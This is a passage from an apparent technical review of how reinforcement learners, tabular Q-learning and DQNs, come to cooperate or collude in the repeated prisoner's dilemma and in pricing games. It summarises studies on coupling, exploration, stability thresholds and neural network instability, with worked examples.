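The limit is about 0.67 for g = 1.8 and 0.18 for g = 1.2. Above the limit, the players end in defection from any starting values. Below it, they end in either defection or the point of equal values, depending on the starting values. At that point with ε = 0.1, the paper's formula implies that cooperating is the greedy action 99% of the time for g = 1.8 and 86% for g = 1.2. Real learners update in finite steps, so they cycle around the point instead of settling there.

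Players who start with different values can behave chaotically, and the proof does not cover them. In Banchio and Mantegazza's simulations, the formula was still reasonably close to the share of time spent cooperating.

### Updating one action or all of them

If cooperation depends on outdated estimates, it should disappear when the learner keeps every estimate up to date. To do that, the learner also updates the action it did not take, using the payoff it would have earned against the other player's actual move. Both updates contain the same term γ · max Q, which cancels when one is subtracted from the other. The gap between the value of defecting and the value of cooperating therefore follows

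new gap = (1 − α) · old gap + α · (2 − g),

whatever either player does. In the example the gap approaches 0.2, and once it is positive it never turns negative again. Alice would defect from round 2 onwards and Bob from round 4, apart from random moves. In other prisoner's dilemmas the added term is T − R or P − S, depending on the other player's move, and both are positive. Banchio and Mantegazza prove a similar result for any game in which each player has one action that is best against everything the others might do.

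In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithm Design, and Pricing*, Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2022) used simulated sellers to test how the update rule affects prices. In the version that Banchio and Mantegazza analyse, two sellers each choose among 100 prices, the cheaper one serves the whole market, and both always charge the price with the highest estimated value. Sellers that updated their estimates for every price could end up at competitive prices, while those that updated only the estimate for the price they had charged could end up close to the monopoly price. According to the working paper *Artificial Intelligence and Pricing*, this contrast appears when the sellers put no weight on future profits (γ = 0). The threat of later punishment cannot influence such sellers, so it cannot explain the high prices.

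However, these sellers did not experiment at random, so their high prices need not come from the cycles that Banchio and Mantegazza describe. Xu and Zhao (2024), in *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion*, prove that without exploration two memoryless learners always settle on the same action, which can be any available action. Sellers can get stuck at a high price because their algorithms assign lower values to all other prices and never update those values.

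Updating every action requires information that an ordinary Q-learner lacks, because a seller must know how much it would have sold at each of the other prices. Partial knowledge also helps. Asker and colleagues found that simple economic reasoning significantly changed the prices of sellers that update one action at a time. Conjeaud (2023), in *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration*, reports that even reasoning as basic as the fact that demand falls when the price rises reduced collusion substantially.

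The remedy may fail in games with several equilibria. Xu and Zhao cite simulations by Decarolis and colleagues of auctions with three unequal bidders, in which updating every action made the bidders compete less.

### Poor exploration and disorganised phases

Abada and Lambin (2020) came to a similar conclusion in a more complicated market. Their programs traded a storable good, with battery operation as the application, and had access only to past market prices and their own payoffs. The programs quickly reached outcomes that looked collusive. Abada and Lambin show that imperfect exploration could be the cause, and that the programs need not be especially sophisticated for this to happen. They also find that a regulator may be able to restore good outcomes by intervening while the programs are still learning, or by requiring them to learn in a decentralised way.

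Coupling does not always bring the players back to cooperation. *Q-learning with biased policy rules* (Compte, 2023) describes a typical run in which memoryless learners alternate between long periods of high and low Q-values. In the high periods, joint cooperation raises both players' values until a disorganised phase, mostly of one-sided and mutual defection, lowers them. This phase also brings the two players' values back into line, which helps them resume cooperation at the same time. If it lasts too long, however, both players become trapped in mostly defecting.

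The example shows why the trap is hard to leave. Ignoring the small effect of exploration on average payoffs, two trapped players value defecting at 5 and cooperating at 1.8 + 0.6 × 5 = 4.8. A player who cooperates alone gets 1.8, and the estimate for cooperating stays at 4.8. If both cooperate in the same round, the estimate rises to 4.98, still below 5. With ε = 0.1, this happens about once in 400 rounds, and in between each player cooperates alone about 19 times, which pulls the estimate back down. If α were above 0.11, one round of joint cooperation would raise the estimate above 5.

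Starting from optimistic Q-values, as Banchio and Mantegazza do in their simulations, therefore gives memoryless cooperation a considerable advantage. Compte mostly starts from unfavourable values and finds that defection can dominate. He also points out that players in the continuous-time model cannot escape the trap, because they never experiment at the same moment.

Even if cooperation is a mistake, a firm may not gain by replacing its program, because the rival's program is still learning and will react to the replacement. Compte lets each owner add a fixed bonus to the value of one action before play begins. When each owner chooses the best bonus given the other's choice, the programs often cooperate more than plain Q-learners, because a bias towards cooperation makes the trap less likely and shorter.

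Conjeaud lets the owners choose the exploration rate instead, and proves that in every equilibrium of this choice both earn more than from permanent mutual defection. In his simulations, each owner chooses a higher rate than would be best for the two together, since the program that explores more learns sooner that defection is profitable. He describes Q-learning as a reactive commitment to cooperation, in which the program can cooperate with a cooperative partner but switches to defection when the partner exploits it. So memoryless learners do respond to defection while they are learning, through their changing Q-values, and their owners can have good reason to keep using them.

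### What remains in the very long run

Banchio and Mantegazza keep the exploration rate fixed and make the updates ever smaller. Dolgopolov (2024), in *Reinforcement learning in a prisoner's dilemma*, reaches a different conclusion by keeping the size of the updates fixed and making exploration ever rarer, as do Xu and Zhao.

They look for the stochastically stable states, where the learners still spend a positive share of their time as ε approaches zero. Suppose one experiment can start the learners on a path away from cooperation, but leaving mutual defection takes two in the same round. The first event has a probability proportional to ε and the second to ε². As ε shrinks, the second becomes so much rarer than the first that the learners spend almost all their time defecting.

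Dolgopolov shows that with ε-greedy exploration, only mutual defection is stochastically stable in the prisoner's dilemma. Cooperation can also be stable under logit exploration, where the probability of an action falls exponentially with the gap between its value and that of the best action. Once mutual defection has given defecting a low value, a logit learner will rarely try it again. Chica and colleagues note that the stability of cooperation requires learning to be fast enough.

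Xu and Zhao extend the result for ε-greedy learners to pricing games and auctions with many actions, and to learners that value the future. The difficult part of their proof is showing that the learners do not cycle forever, since a single experiment often leads back to cooperation, as it did for Alice and Bob. Suppose that only Bob experiments for a long time. Each spell of mutual defection lowers Alice's value of defecting, and that value cannot rise while she cooperates without experimenting. Once it is close to 5, a spell of defection by Bob can push her value of cooperating below it, after which both of them always defect.

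In practice Alice also experiments, which can undo the progress. When a Q-learner tries an action, it adds γ times its current best value to the payoff. For example, a seller with γ = 0.95 that earns 1 in every round has a best value of 20. If it tries a very low price that earns only 0.1, the target for that price is 0.1 + 0.95 × 20 = 19.1, although charging it forever would be worth 2. Such inflated values lead sellers to undercut each other, find that the low price earns too little, and return to high prices.

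Xu and Zhao model the process as a random walk towards the competitive outcome. The expected time to reach it grows roughly in proportion to the distance if steps forward are more likely than steps back, and exponentially if steps back are more likely. A higher γ lengthens the walk and makes steps back more likely, so the time needed rises faster than exponentially with γ. When Xu and Zhao stopped just one of the two sellers from making unprofitable experiments, the pair reached the competitive price in a manageable time. They give the same explanation for Lambin's finding that prices are competitive when a new entrant experiments and the established firm no longer does.

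Their simulations of the prisoner's dilemma also contradict three predictions of the continuous-time model. Less exploration should produce more cooperation, but lowering ε from 0.1 to 0.00001 reduced cooperation for g up to 1.6. The discount factor should make no difference, but lowering γ from 0.99 to 0.01 reduced cooperation over the same range. Smaller updates should bring the simulations closer to the model, but with ε at 0.00001 and α reduced from 0.05 to 0.005, cooperation appeared only from about g = 1.8. Given enough time, learners with this smaller α defected even at g = 1.87, where defecting on a cooperator gains only 7% of the difference between R and P.

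Xu and Zhao attribute the discrepancy to the averaging. In the continuous-time model, players who start with identical values stay identical. In real play, one player experiments while the other does not, and the resulting differences can build up until both defect permanently. They regard the coupled cycles as a symptom and think cooperation lasts as long as it does because Q-values are repeatedly inflated.

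This makes memoryless cooperation temporary in theory, but it can last a very long time. For some parameter values, the learners needed more rounds to stop cooperating than Xu and Zhao could simulate, and a firm could easily retire its pricing program before then.

### Learners with memory

Supporters of the equilibrium view accept that some collusion is a by-product. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Collusion*, call it spurious, and note that learning programs sometimes reach high prices even in markets designed to make collusion impossible. They reserve "genuine" for high prices sustained by reward and punishment, and study how the rate and type of exploration affect which kind appears. Among supporters of the by-product view, Banchio and Mantegazza leave out strategies that respond to past play in order to isolate coupling, and Xu and Zhao limit their result to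 memoryless learners. They accept that memory can make collusion self-enforcing.

The main reply to the by-product view is that learners with memory do find strategies that punish defection. In Calvano and colleagues' study, sellers punished price cuts and then gradually raised their prices again, and in Bertrand and colleagues' study, players learned win-stay, lose-shift. The two kinds of cooperation can be told apart by giving a learner correct information about what its other actions would earn. A memoryless learner would then defect, but a player who faces win-stay, lose-shift in the example would learn that defecting after mutual cooperation is worth less than cooperating, and would have no reason to change.

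Even when players learn an equilibrium strategy, they may have found it through coupling. In the proof by Bertrand and colleagues, the players stop defecting for the same reason Alice and Bob do after round 2, and their coupling is perfect because they share a Q-table. Memory makes genuine cooperation possible but does not guarantee it. Chica and colleagues classify the high prices in their own proof as spurious, even though their firms remember the previous round.

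Meylahn and Schäfer study learners that have a memory and keep exploring. These learners fit neither account well, because their exploration keeps disturbing any equilibrium they reach, but their memory also means they can punish defection.

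## The view that learners which keep exploring never settle on one strategy

A firm that lets a program set its prices has good reason to keep the program learning. Demand shifts, rivals replace their own programs, and a program that has stopped exploring will not detect when a different price becomes better. Yet most pricing studies let the exploration rate ε decay towards zero. Meylahn and Schäfer argue that researchers should instead study learners with a constant ε and a constant learning rate α. Such learners never settle permanently on one pair of strategies. They may cooperate for a million rounds, switch to mutual defection and later return to cooperation.

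Meylahn and Schäfer use occupation time to measure how much of the time the learners cooperate. They argue that this measure also suits regulators, because the harm to customers depends on how long prices stay high as well as on how high they are. A common objection to the pricing experiments is that the punishments the sellers learned may be an artefact of fading exploration. Occupation time avoids this objection because it measures cooperation that persists while both learners keep exploring.

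### Average learning and random fluctuations

A learner's Q-values change partly through the average effect of its updates, which depends on the strategies both players currently hold, and partly through chance, because a few unusual rounds in a row can push an estimate far from its average path. Barfuss and Meylahn separated these two influences in two games with R = 1 and P = 0. One had T = 1.5 and S = −0.2, and the other had T = 1.25 and S = −0.25.

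They first worked out which strategies are best replies to themselves when both players explore. Always defect still qualifies at any γ. Win-stay, lose-shift requires

γ > [2(T − 1) + ε(1 − S − T)] / [2(1 − ε)²].

In the game with T = 1.5, this means that γ must exceed 0.5 without exploration, 0.60 at ε = 0.1 and 0.93 at ε = 0.3. (The condition differs slightly from the one for ordinary Q-learners because Barfuss and Meylahn use Expected SARSA.)

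Grim trigger is a best reply to itself only when γ is between a lower and an upper limit. At ε = 0.01 in the same game, the upper limit is about 0.986. After mutual defection, a player more patient than this does better to cooperate alone until the partner cooperates by chance, since that restores cooperation for a long time.

Barfuss and Meylahn then removed the randomness from learning by replacing every update with its exact average. They set γ to 0.99 and started the learners from 250 random sets of Q-values. At best, 40% to 50% of the starts led to win-stay, lose-shift, and only when α and ε were no larger than about 0.1. With larger values, more than half of the starts led to always defect. In the extreme case where each player switches immediately to the best reply, at most 4 of the 256 strategy pairs lead to win-stay, lose-shift.

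To reintroduce chance, they had each player keep its strategy fixed for a batch of K rounds and then update its Q-values from the averages over that batch. A larger batch brings the learner closer to the average path. With batches of 4,096 rounds in one game and 2,048 in the other, α = 0.3 and ε = 0.1, the share of runs in win-stay, lose-shift rose steadily to more than 80%. Without chance, most starting points would have led to always defect at these values of α and ε.

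The difference comes from the other two equilibria, always defect and grim trigger. The shares of runs in these two rose at first and then fell, while the share in win-stay, lose-shift kept growing. If learning followed its average path exactly, two learners that reached always defect would stay there forever. Random fluctuations can push them out, and Barfuss and Meylahn suggest that this happens less often with win-stay, lose-shift.

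Cooperation still depended on the settings. At ε = 0.3 it was low, even though γ = 0.99 is high enough for win-stay, lose-shift to be an equilibrium in both games, so the existence of a cooperative equilibrium does not guarantee cooperation. At ε = 0.03 the learners took longer to find that equilibrium. A larger α made learning faster but in some cases reduced cooperation. Learners that updated after every round needed about a million rounds to reach high cooperation, compared with about 100,000 for the batch learners. Barfuss and Meylahn think that a well-known experiment by Sandholm and Crites in the 1990s found little cooperation between two learners because its runs were too short and included too little exploration.

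### How the learning rate and discount factor matter

In *Emergence of Cooperation in Two-agent Repeated Games with Reinforcement Learning*, Ding, Zheng and colleagues (2023) varied α and γ for ordinary Q-learners with ε = 0.01 and payoffs of R = 1, P = 0, T = 1.2 and S = −0.2. Cooperation was high when α was low and γ was high. At α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, for example, both players followed win-stay, lose-shift. At α = 0.9 and γ = 0.5, they almost always defected. When both parameters were 0.1, the players moved between mutual cooperation and mutual defection but spent more time defecting.

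Near the border between high cooperation and defection, at α = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, the players became more tolerant. A player whose partner had just defected often cooperated again, and the partner could exploit this by defecting every other round. Ding and colleagues suggest that tolerance could serve as an early warning that cooperation is about to fail.

They locate the border with two calculations. The first finds the γ at which a player is indifferent between retaliating against and tolerating a partner that defects every other round. For their payoffs this γ is 0.57, but the formula in the paper has a sign error and gives 0.48. The second finds when a single unexpected defection by the tolerant player makes the exploiter return to cooperation, which puts the border at α = 0.51 for γ = 0.9. Cooperation breaks down close to this α in the simulations. But the calculation does not explain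 why cooperation fails above the border, because in it a larger α makes the exploiter more likely to return to cooperation.

Ding and colleagues also switched exploration off after 200 million rounds. Play then froze in a single repeating pattern, which, depending on the run, was cooperation, defection, alternation between the two, or one-sided exploitation. An experiment in which ε decays to zero may likewise record a pattern that would have changed if exploration had continued.

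At α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, exploration increased cooperation when the temptation to defect was small and reduced it when the temptation was larger. At some other settings, it made almost no difference. Ding and colleagues contrast this with Barfuss and Meylahn, who they say found that exploration always helps. But Barfuss and Meylahn attributed the benefit to the randomness of the learning process, and also found that too much exploration prevents cooperation.

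### Why the learners keep returning to the same strategies

Meylahn and Schäfer use the idea that some strategies are harder to disrupt than others to make a prediction about ordinary Q-learners. They track which of the 256 strategy pairs the learners hold, but not the learners' exact Q-values, which determine how close two learners with the same greedy actions are to switching.

Their theorem concerns strategies that are a best reply to at least one strategy. If α is small enough, the learners will return infinitely often to every pair of such strategies, whatever Q-values they start with. These pairs always include both learners using always defect. They also include both using win-stay, lose-shift whenever that is an equilibrium, and mismatched pairs such as always defect against win-stay, lose-shift.

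The proof relies on exploration making every sequence of moves possible. At ε = 0.1, any given pair of actions has a probability of at least 0.05², or 0.25%, in each round. So for any number of rounds K, both players have some chance of moving exactly as two particular strategies would, whatever their real strategies are. Each learner then seems to face a fixed opponent. A known error bound for Q-learning with a constant α implies that, if K is large enough, the learner's Q-values can come close enough to the correct ones for it to adopt the best reply to that opponent. The same chance arises in every later block of K rounds, so the learners must eventually return to each of these pairs.

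The theorem does not establish how often they return, and one visit every trillion rounds would satisfy it. It also requires a very small α. For the discount factors in Meylahn and Schäfer's main simulations, their explicit limit on α is below 0.0004 whatever the payoffs, but the simulations use α = 0.1 and above. The theorem may well hold for values above the limit, but the proof does not cover them.

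Meylahn and Schäfer also conjecture that the share of time spent in each strategy pair settles at a value that does not depend on where the learners started. A standard proof would require four conditions, and they can verify three. The fourth is, roughly, that randomness smooths out small differences in the starting Q-values. They do not know whether it holds, but they expect that adding random noise to the payoffs would probably solve the problem.

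### The smallest gap between Q-values

A learner is most likely to change its strategy in the state where the Q-values of the two actions are closest. Meylahn and Schäfer therefore measure the stability of a strategy by its smallest gap, which is the smallest difference in any state between the correct Q-values of the two actions. They predict that cooperation will dominate when the smallest gap is larger for win-stay, lose-shift than for always defect.

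Without exploration, defecting against a player who always defects earns P and cooperating earns S. Future payoffs are the same either way, so the gap in value between the two actions is P − S in every state.

For win-stay, lose-shift, the comparison behind its equilibrium condition also gives the gap. After CC or DD, cooperating earns R and then R, while defecting earns T and then P, so the gap is

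R + γR − T − γP = R − T + γ(R − P).

After CD or DC, defecting earns P and then R, while cooperating earns S and then P. That gap is P − S + γ(R − P), which is always larger because P − S is positive and R − T is negative. The strategy is therefore most vulnerable after CC and DD. Setting its gap there equal to the gap for always defect gives R − T + γ(R − P) = P − S, or

γ = (T + P − R − S)/(R − P).

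Above this value, win-stay, lose-shift has the larger gap. The threshold is stricter than the condition for win-stay, lose-shift to be an equilibrium, which only requires its gap to be positive.

With exploration, the boundary becomes

γ = 2(T + P − R − S) / {(1 − ε)[2(R − P) + ε(P + S − R − T)]}.

Take T = 1, R = 0.7, P = 0.1 and S = 0. The numerator is 2 × 0.4 = 0.8. At ε = 0.1 the denominator is 0.9 × (1.2 − 0.16) = 0.936, so the threshold for γ is 0.85. The threshold is 0.67 without exploration, 0.68 at ε = 0.01 and 1.14 at ε = 0.2. Since γ must be below 1, always defect is more stable at ε = 0.2 however patient the players are. The threshold passes 1 at an ε of about 0.16.

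At γ = 0.85, raising ε from 0 to 0.2 shrinks the gap for win-stay, lose-shift from 0.21 to 0.02, because a partner that often moves at random makes the reward for cooperating less certain. The gap for always defect rises slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12. Win-stay, lose-shift is still an equilibrium at ε = 0.2, but a small error in the estimates is enough to disrupt it.

The table applies the formula to games from earlier sections as well.

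| T, R, P, S | Equilibrium for γ above (ε = 0) | More stable than always defect for γ above (ε = 0) | Same threshold at ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0.7, 0.1, 0 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.85 |
| 3.8, 3.6, 2, 1.8 | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| 50, 48, 25, 12 | 0.09 | 0.65 | 0.84 |
| 50, 40, 25, 12 | 0.67 | 1.53 (impossible) | 2.07 (impossible) |
| 4, 3, 1, 0 | 0.5 | 1 (impossible) | 1.31 (impossible) |

In the last two games, patient players can sustain cooperation with win-stay, lose-shift, but the formula predicts that learners who keep exploring will spend most of their time defecting. In the game that Bertrand and colleagues used, with payoffs of 3.8, 3.6, 2 and 1.8, the formula predicts cooperation for most values of γ. Results from one prisoner's dilemma may therefore be a poor guide to another, even if the same strategies are equilibria in both.

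### Testing the boundary

Meylahn and Schäfer tested the formula with T = 1 and S = 0, varying R and P over most of the range that a prisoner's dilemma allows. They used three values each for α and ε, from 0.1 to 0.2, and four values of γ, from 0.55 to 0.85. They ran ten simulations of 200 million rounds for each of the 13,680 resulting combinations. One run started with all Q-values at the highest possible payoff and one with all of them at the lowest. Three started at the correct Q-values for always defect, grim trigger and win-stay, lose-shift, and five started at random values.

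Meylahn and Schäfer counted how long both players held the same strategy, for five strategies: always defect, grim trigger, win-stay-lose-shift, always cooperate and lose-shift. These five matching pairs made up between 77% and 90% of the time on average, depending on α and ε. Grim trigger hardly ever appeared. They classified the outcome as cooperative if the last three pairs together took up more than half of the time spent in all five.

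The predictions were evaluated with the macro F1 score. For cooperative and uncooperative outcomes separately, this combines the share of predictions that were right with the share of actual cases that the formula identified, then averages the two results. A perfect rule scores 1, and a rule that always predicts defection scores at most 0.5. The formula scored between 0.85 and 0.95 across the settings. Moving the boundary in either direction lowered the score, which suggests that the formula places it about right.

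The result depends on what counts as cooperation. Lose-shift counts as cooperative here, although two lose-shift players cooperate in only half of all rounds. Meylahn and Schäfer therefore repeated the test using the players' actions. The score was about 0.95 for predicting whether mutual defection would occur in less than half of all rounds, but between 0.6 and 0.7 for predicting whether mutual cooperation would occur in at least half.

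Exploration partly explains the lower score. Even two players who never abandon win-stay, lose-shift both cooperate in only 82% of rounds at ε = 0.1 and 67% at ε = 0.2, because each random defection also triggers a round of punishment. At ε = 0.2, learners who both played win-stay, lose-shift 70% of the time and both played always-defect the rest of the time would fall just short of 50% mutual cooperation. When Meylahn and Schäfer lowered the threshold to half of what two win-stay, lose-shift players would achieve, the scores rose to between 0.7 and 0.9. One-sided defection was also common near the boundary, and each player was the exploiter about equally often. Meylahn and Schäfer conclude that the formula predicts when mutual defection stops dominating but is less reliable for predicting full cooperation.

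They also caution that cooperating most of the time is not enough for collusion, which would also require that it be in the firms' interest to use such programs.

### When 200 million rounds are too few

Meylahn and Schäfer left small values of α and ε out of their main simulations because the results at those values still depended on the initial Q-values after 200 million rounds. They found this in a preliminary test that compared ten starting points for values from 0.01 to 0.20. When α and ε were both low, some runs had spent most of their time cooperating and others most of it defecting.

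When exploration is low, learners rarely make the random moves that could disturb a strategy, and when the learning rate is also low, each such move changes the Q-values very little. A pair of learners may then need an enormous number of rounds to leave even the less stable equilibrium. The lowest ε at which the starting point stopped mattering was roughly proportional to γ/α, so halving α roughly doubled it. In a wide range of settings at γ = 0.85, the averages looked similar but the learners still switched strategies only after very long periods.

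The formula was less accurate in this region, scoring 0.85 at α = ε = 0.05 and 0.82 at α = ε = 0.025. The simulations had not reached the very long run, so these scores do not show that the theory is wrong about it.

This weakens the practical argument for the view. A seller that changed its price every minute would need about 380 years to play 200 million rounds. Exploration also costs money whenever the random price is a bad one, so a firm would probably prefer a low ε, and the initial Q-values matter for longest when ε is low. The firm's program would keep exploring, as Meylahn and Schäfer assume, but its behaviour while in use could depend more on those initial values than on which equilibrium is more stable.

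### What the smallest gap leaves out

How easily learners leave an equilibrium depends on both the gap they have to overcome and the size of the random fluctuations. Meylahn and Schäfer ignore the fluctuations because ε is the same in every equilibrium, but they acknowledge that the Q-values may fluctuate more in some equilibria than in others.

A simpler case shows how much this can matter. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, analysed self-play without memory in a stag hunt, where both mutual cooperation and mutual defection are equilibria. The learners update from batches of B rounds. When exploration is rare but each batch still contains many random moves, the expected time before they leave an equilibrium grows exponentially with

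- B(R − T)²/[α(T − P)²] for mutual cooperation
- B(P − S)²/[α(R − S)²] for mutual defection.

The gaps, R − T and P − S, are in the numerator, which supports the idea behind the boundary. The terms in the denominator reflect the fluctuations. For example, while both players are defecting, a player that tries cooperating gets R if the partner also tries it and S otherwise, so a large difference between R and S makes the estimated value of cooperating unstable.

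Comparing the gaps can give a different result from comparing the full expressions. If R = 4, T = 3, P = 2 and S = 0, the gap is 1 for cooperation and 2 for defection, so comparing gaps favours defection. But the full expressions are B/α for cooperation and 0.25B/α for defection, so the learners leave defection much sooner and spend most of their time cooperating. Nobody has derived similar expressions for the repeated prisoner's dilemma with memory, which has four states and many more ways to leave an equilibrium. Geng and colleagues simulated that game, and their learners moved from always defect to win-stay, lose-shift, but the exploration rate fell from 1 to 0.01.

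Meylahn and Schäfer's formula also omits the learning rate, α. Learning rates of 0.1 and 0.2 gave similar results, but the results of Ding and colleagues suggest that the rate matters over a wider range. For their payoffs and ε = 0.01, the formula gives a threshold of 0.41 and so predicts cooperation at γ = 0.5, but their learners almost always defected at α = 0.9.

The boundary also applies only to learners that store their Q-values in a table and remember one round. With a longer memory, there are more states in which the order of the Q-values could change. In a neural network, an update in one state also shifts the values in other states, so a gap wide enough to keep a strategy stable in a table may not be wide enough in a DQN.

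## Whether neural networks make convergence slower or less stable

All three explanations are based mostly on tabular learners, which change their estimates for a state only when they visit it. In a neural network, one update usually changes the estimates for several states.

### How one update changes several states

A very simple network for the four-state game has one input for each state, set to 1 for the current state and 0 for the others. Each input has one weight for cooperating and one for defecting. Each action also has a bias, a number that the network adds to that action's value in every state. Without the biases, this network would be a table with one value for each action in each state.

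In the example from the introduction, the learner defected after CC, with an estimate of 420 for that action and a target of 275. Gradient descent changes the weight and the bias equally because the estimate depends equally on both. If the step size is set so that the estimate falls by 21.75, as it did in the table update, half of that fall comes from the bias, so the value of defecting also falls by about 10.9 in the three states the learner did not visit. The other starting values in this table are illustrative.

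| State | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting before | After the table update | After the network update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC | 400 | 420 | 398.25 | 398.25 |
| CD | 230 | 250 | 250 | 239.1 |
| DC | 230 | 250 | 250 | 239.1 |
| DD | 245 | 250 | 250 | 239.1 |

The table learner switches from always defect to grim trigger. The network switches to win-stay, lose-shift, because after mutual defection (DD) its estimated value for cooperating is now higher than for defecting, even though the round contained no information about DD. If the other player follows grim trigger, as in the original example, this ranking is wrong, because cooperating after DD earns 12 instead of 25.

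Networks are useful in large games mainly because they share what they learn across similar states. *Beyond Human Intervention* (2025) lists the isolation of table entries as a weakness, because a table cannot apply what it learned in one state to another that is almost identical. A seller that has learned how to respond to a price of 1.70 can probably respond similarly to 1.74. Sharing helps less in the prisoner's dilemma, because a table has only eight values to learn and the four states often call for different actions.

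The choice of inputs also matters. Suppose that the network has just two inputs, the players' last actions, and no hidden layer. Its estimate of the advantage of cooperating over defecting is then a constant, plus an amount for the player's own last action, plus an amount for the other player's. It follows that

advantage after CC + advantage after DD = advantage after CD + advantage after DC.

Win-stay, lose-shift requires both terms on the left to be positive and both on the right to be negative, so this network cannot represent it. It can represent always defect, grim trigger and tit-for-tat. Adding a hidden layer removes the restriction, but the network still has to learn to treat CC and DD alike even though they differ in both inputs. The network that Bertrand and colleagues trained cooperated after CD for a while before unlearning this, possibly because the states share weights.

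In *Algorithmic Collusion: Insights from Deep Learning*, Hettich (2021) found that changing the inputs to DQNs greatly increased their profits. The DQNs set prices in the market that Calvano and colleagues had used, and at first received each firm's last price. When he gave them the average, lowest and highest of those prices instead, the profit gain in markets with three firms rose from 30% to 57%. Hettich suggests that with this summary, the networks no longer had to distinguish important price cuts from small fluctuations.

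### Moving targets and inflated values

Deep Q-learning computes the network's training targets partly from the network's own estimates. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook-style introduction, identifies this as the source of new instability when a network replaces the table. Raising an estimate can raise its target by even more.

Suppose that the two-input network codes cooperation as 2 and defection as 1 and has a bias. Two players who follow win-stay, lose-shift have just both defected. They now cooperate, and the next state is CC, where cooperating is again the best action. Training on this round changes each weight in proportion to its input. If the value of cooperating after DD rises by 1, the value of cooperating after CC therefore rises by

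(1 × 1 + 1 × 2 + 1 × 2)/(1 × 1 + 1 × 1 + 1 × 1) = 5/3.

With γ = 0.9, the target rises by 1.5 for every 1 that the estimate rises, so the estimate never catches up. In tabular Q-learning, the target rises by only γ for every 1 that the estimate rises if the next state and best action are the same as the current ones, and otherwise it does not change.

In ordinary play the two players would stay in CC, and training on those rounds would pull the inflated value back down. The danger is greater if the program trains on DD rounds much more often than the players now visit DD. Hettich notes that learning about one policy while following another can make a network's estimates diverge. A target network only delays this feedback. If the program trained only on the DD round and fitted each target fully, the gap between target and estimate would still grow by half each time the network's weights were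 copied to the target network.

The maximum in the target also causes error. Suppose that both actions in a state are worth 250, and that each estimate is independently 10 too high or 10 too low with equal probability. The higher estimate is 260 three times out of four, so the average maximum is 255. If new errors of this size keep arising in a state that leads back to itself, the bias grows until it equals 0.9 × (bias + 5), which gives 45. Tables have this problem too, but a network adds errors of its own by sharing weights between states. More actions also increase the bias, because with 15 prices and independent errors, at least one estimate will almost always be 10 too high.

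Overestimating every value by the same amount does not change the greedy actions. The bias matters when it differs between states, and it is largest where the two actions are close in value. For two win-stay, lose-shift players, those states are CC and DD. Cooperating after CC leads back to CC, where the bias is larger than in DC, the state that follows defection, so the bias should favour cooperation. Double DQN reduces the bias by choosing the best action with one network and valuing it with another. When Hettich tried it in markets with more than two firms, the profit gain did not increase significantly.

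All of these errors affect the other player once they change a greedy action. In the example above, the network's update changed the learner's action after both CC and DD, so the other player faces new transition probabilities in two states. The other player's network then trains on the unexpected results, which may change that player's actions in states that neither player has visited. These changes do not necessarily reduce cooperation. Barfuss and Meylahn found that random fluctuations helped tabular learners escape from mutual defection, and errors from shared weights might have a similar effect, but there is little evidence either way.

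### How a punishment could disappear

If two players follow grim trigger, have stopped exploring and cooperate in every round, they visit only the state CC. In tabular Q-learning, the values for the other three states then stay fixed, so the threat of punishment remains even though neither player ever tests it.

A player using the simple network with a shared bias may not keep playing grim trigger. Suppose its value of cooperating after CC is 380 and still rising towards the correct value of 400. Half of the increase comes from the bias, so the value of cooperating also rises by 10 in all the other states. If cooperating was worth 245 in those states and defecting 250, cooperating is now worth 255, and the player has changed from grim trigger to always cooperate. Its payoffs are the same as before, but it would no longer punish a partner that defected.

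This drift follows from the update rule, but in this simple case it stops when the value after CC is correct, because the error driving it is then zero. Real networks may drift for longer. Many programs use the Adam optimiser, which scales each step by the recent size of the gradients and so can keep changing the weights noticeably when the errors are small. But the replay buffer may still contain rounds from the other three states, and training on them helps hold their values in place.

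The closest experimental evidence comes from Frick's *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026), which used soft actor-critic, a method in which one network estimates values and another sets the price. Sellers that had learned to punish price cuts after 50,000 periods tended to lose this ability only once identical experiences had filled the whole replay buffer. Drift would produce this pattern, but the sellers were not DQNs and Frick did not test this explanation separately.

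### What the convergence theorems assume

Convergence theorems exist for DQNs, but they cover a single learner and need stronger assumptions than the theorem for tabular Q-learning. *A Theoretical Analysis of Deep Q-Learning* (2019) assumes large batches and replaces the replay buffer with independent training samples. Each update of the target network then amounts to one step of value iteration, a standard method that repeatedly recomputes all values from the previous ones.

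Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain that a network with more adjustable numbers can approximate the correct values more closely. Even a small network has more than enough for the prisoner's dilemma. One with two inputs, 32 hidden units and two outputs has 162 adjustable numbers, including biases, to represent eight values. Hettich's pricing network had 1,647 adjustable numbers to represent 3,375 values.

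Zhang, Li and Wang (2023), in *On the Convergence and Sample Complexity Analysis of Deep Q-Networks*, come closer to practice by including ε-greedy exploration. They show that a higher ε widens the region in which the learner converges but slows convergence. With two learners, however, a higher ε also changes the game, because each player has to respond to the other's random moves.

The theorems all assume a fixed environment. A learning opponent violates that assumption, and slow target updates then become a problem. With γ = 0.9, each step of value iteration may close only 10% of the remaining distance to the correct values, so halving the distance can take about seven copies of the target network. *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (2026) gives each seller its own DQN and copies the target network every 100 steps, so seven copies take 700 rounds at one training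 step per round. If the opponent changes its strategy more often than that, the learner is always adapting to a strategy the opponent has already dropped.

A small training error also does not show that the values are right. Rawat and Rust point out that adding a constant to every correct value produces an error of only 1 − γ times that constant. With γ = 0.9, values that are all too high by 50 miss their targets by 5. A constant shift is harmless because it does not change the greedy actions, but the example shows why researchers should check the learned strategy as well as the training error.

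### Experiments in the prisoner's dilemma

The best-known comparison of tables and networks in this game is Sandholm and Crites's *Multiagent reinforcement learning in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (1996). They trained Q-learners with either lookup tables or recurrent networks, which can in theory carry information forward from any earlier round, and varied the history length and the exploration schedule. All the learners found the best reply to a fixed tit-for-tat player. They all had difficulty against another learner, and those with tables, longer histories and longer exploration did best.

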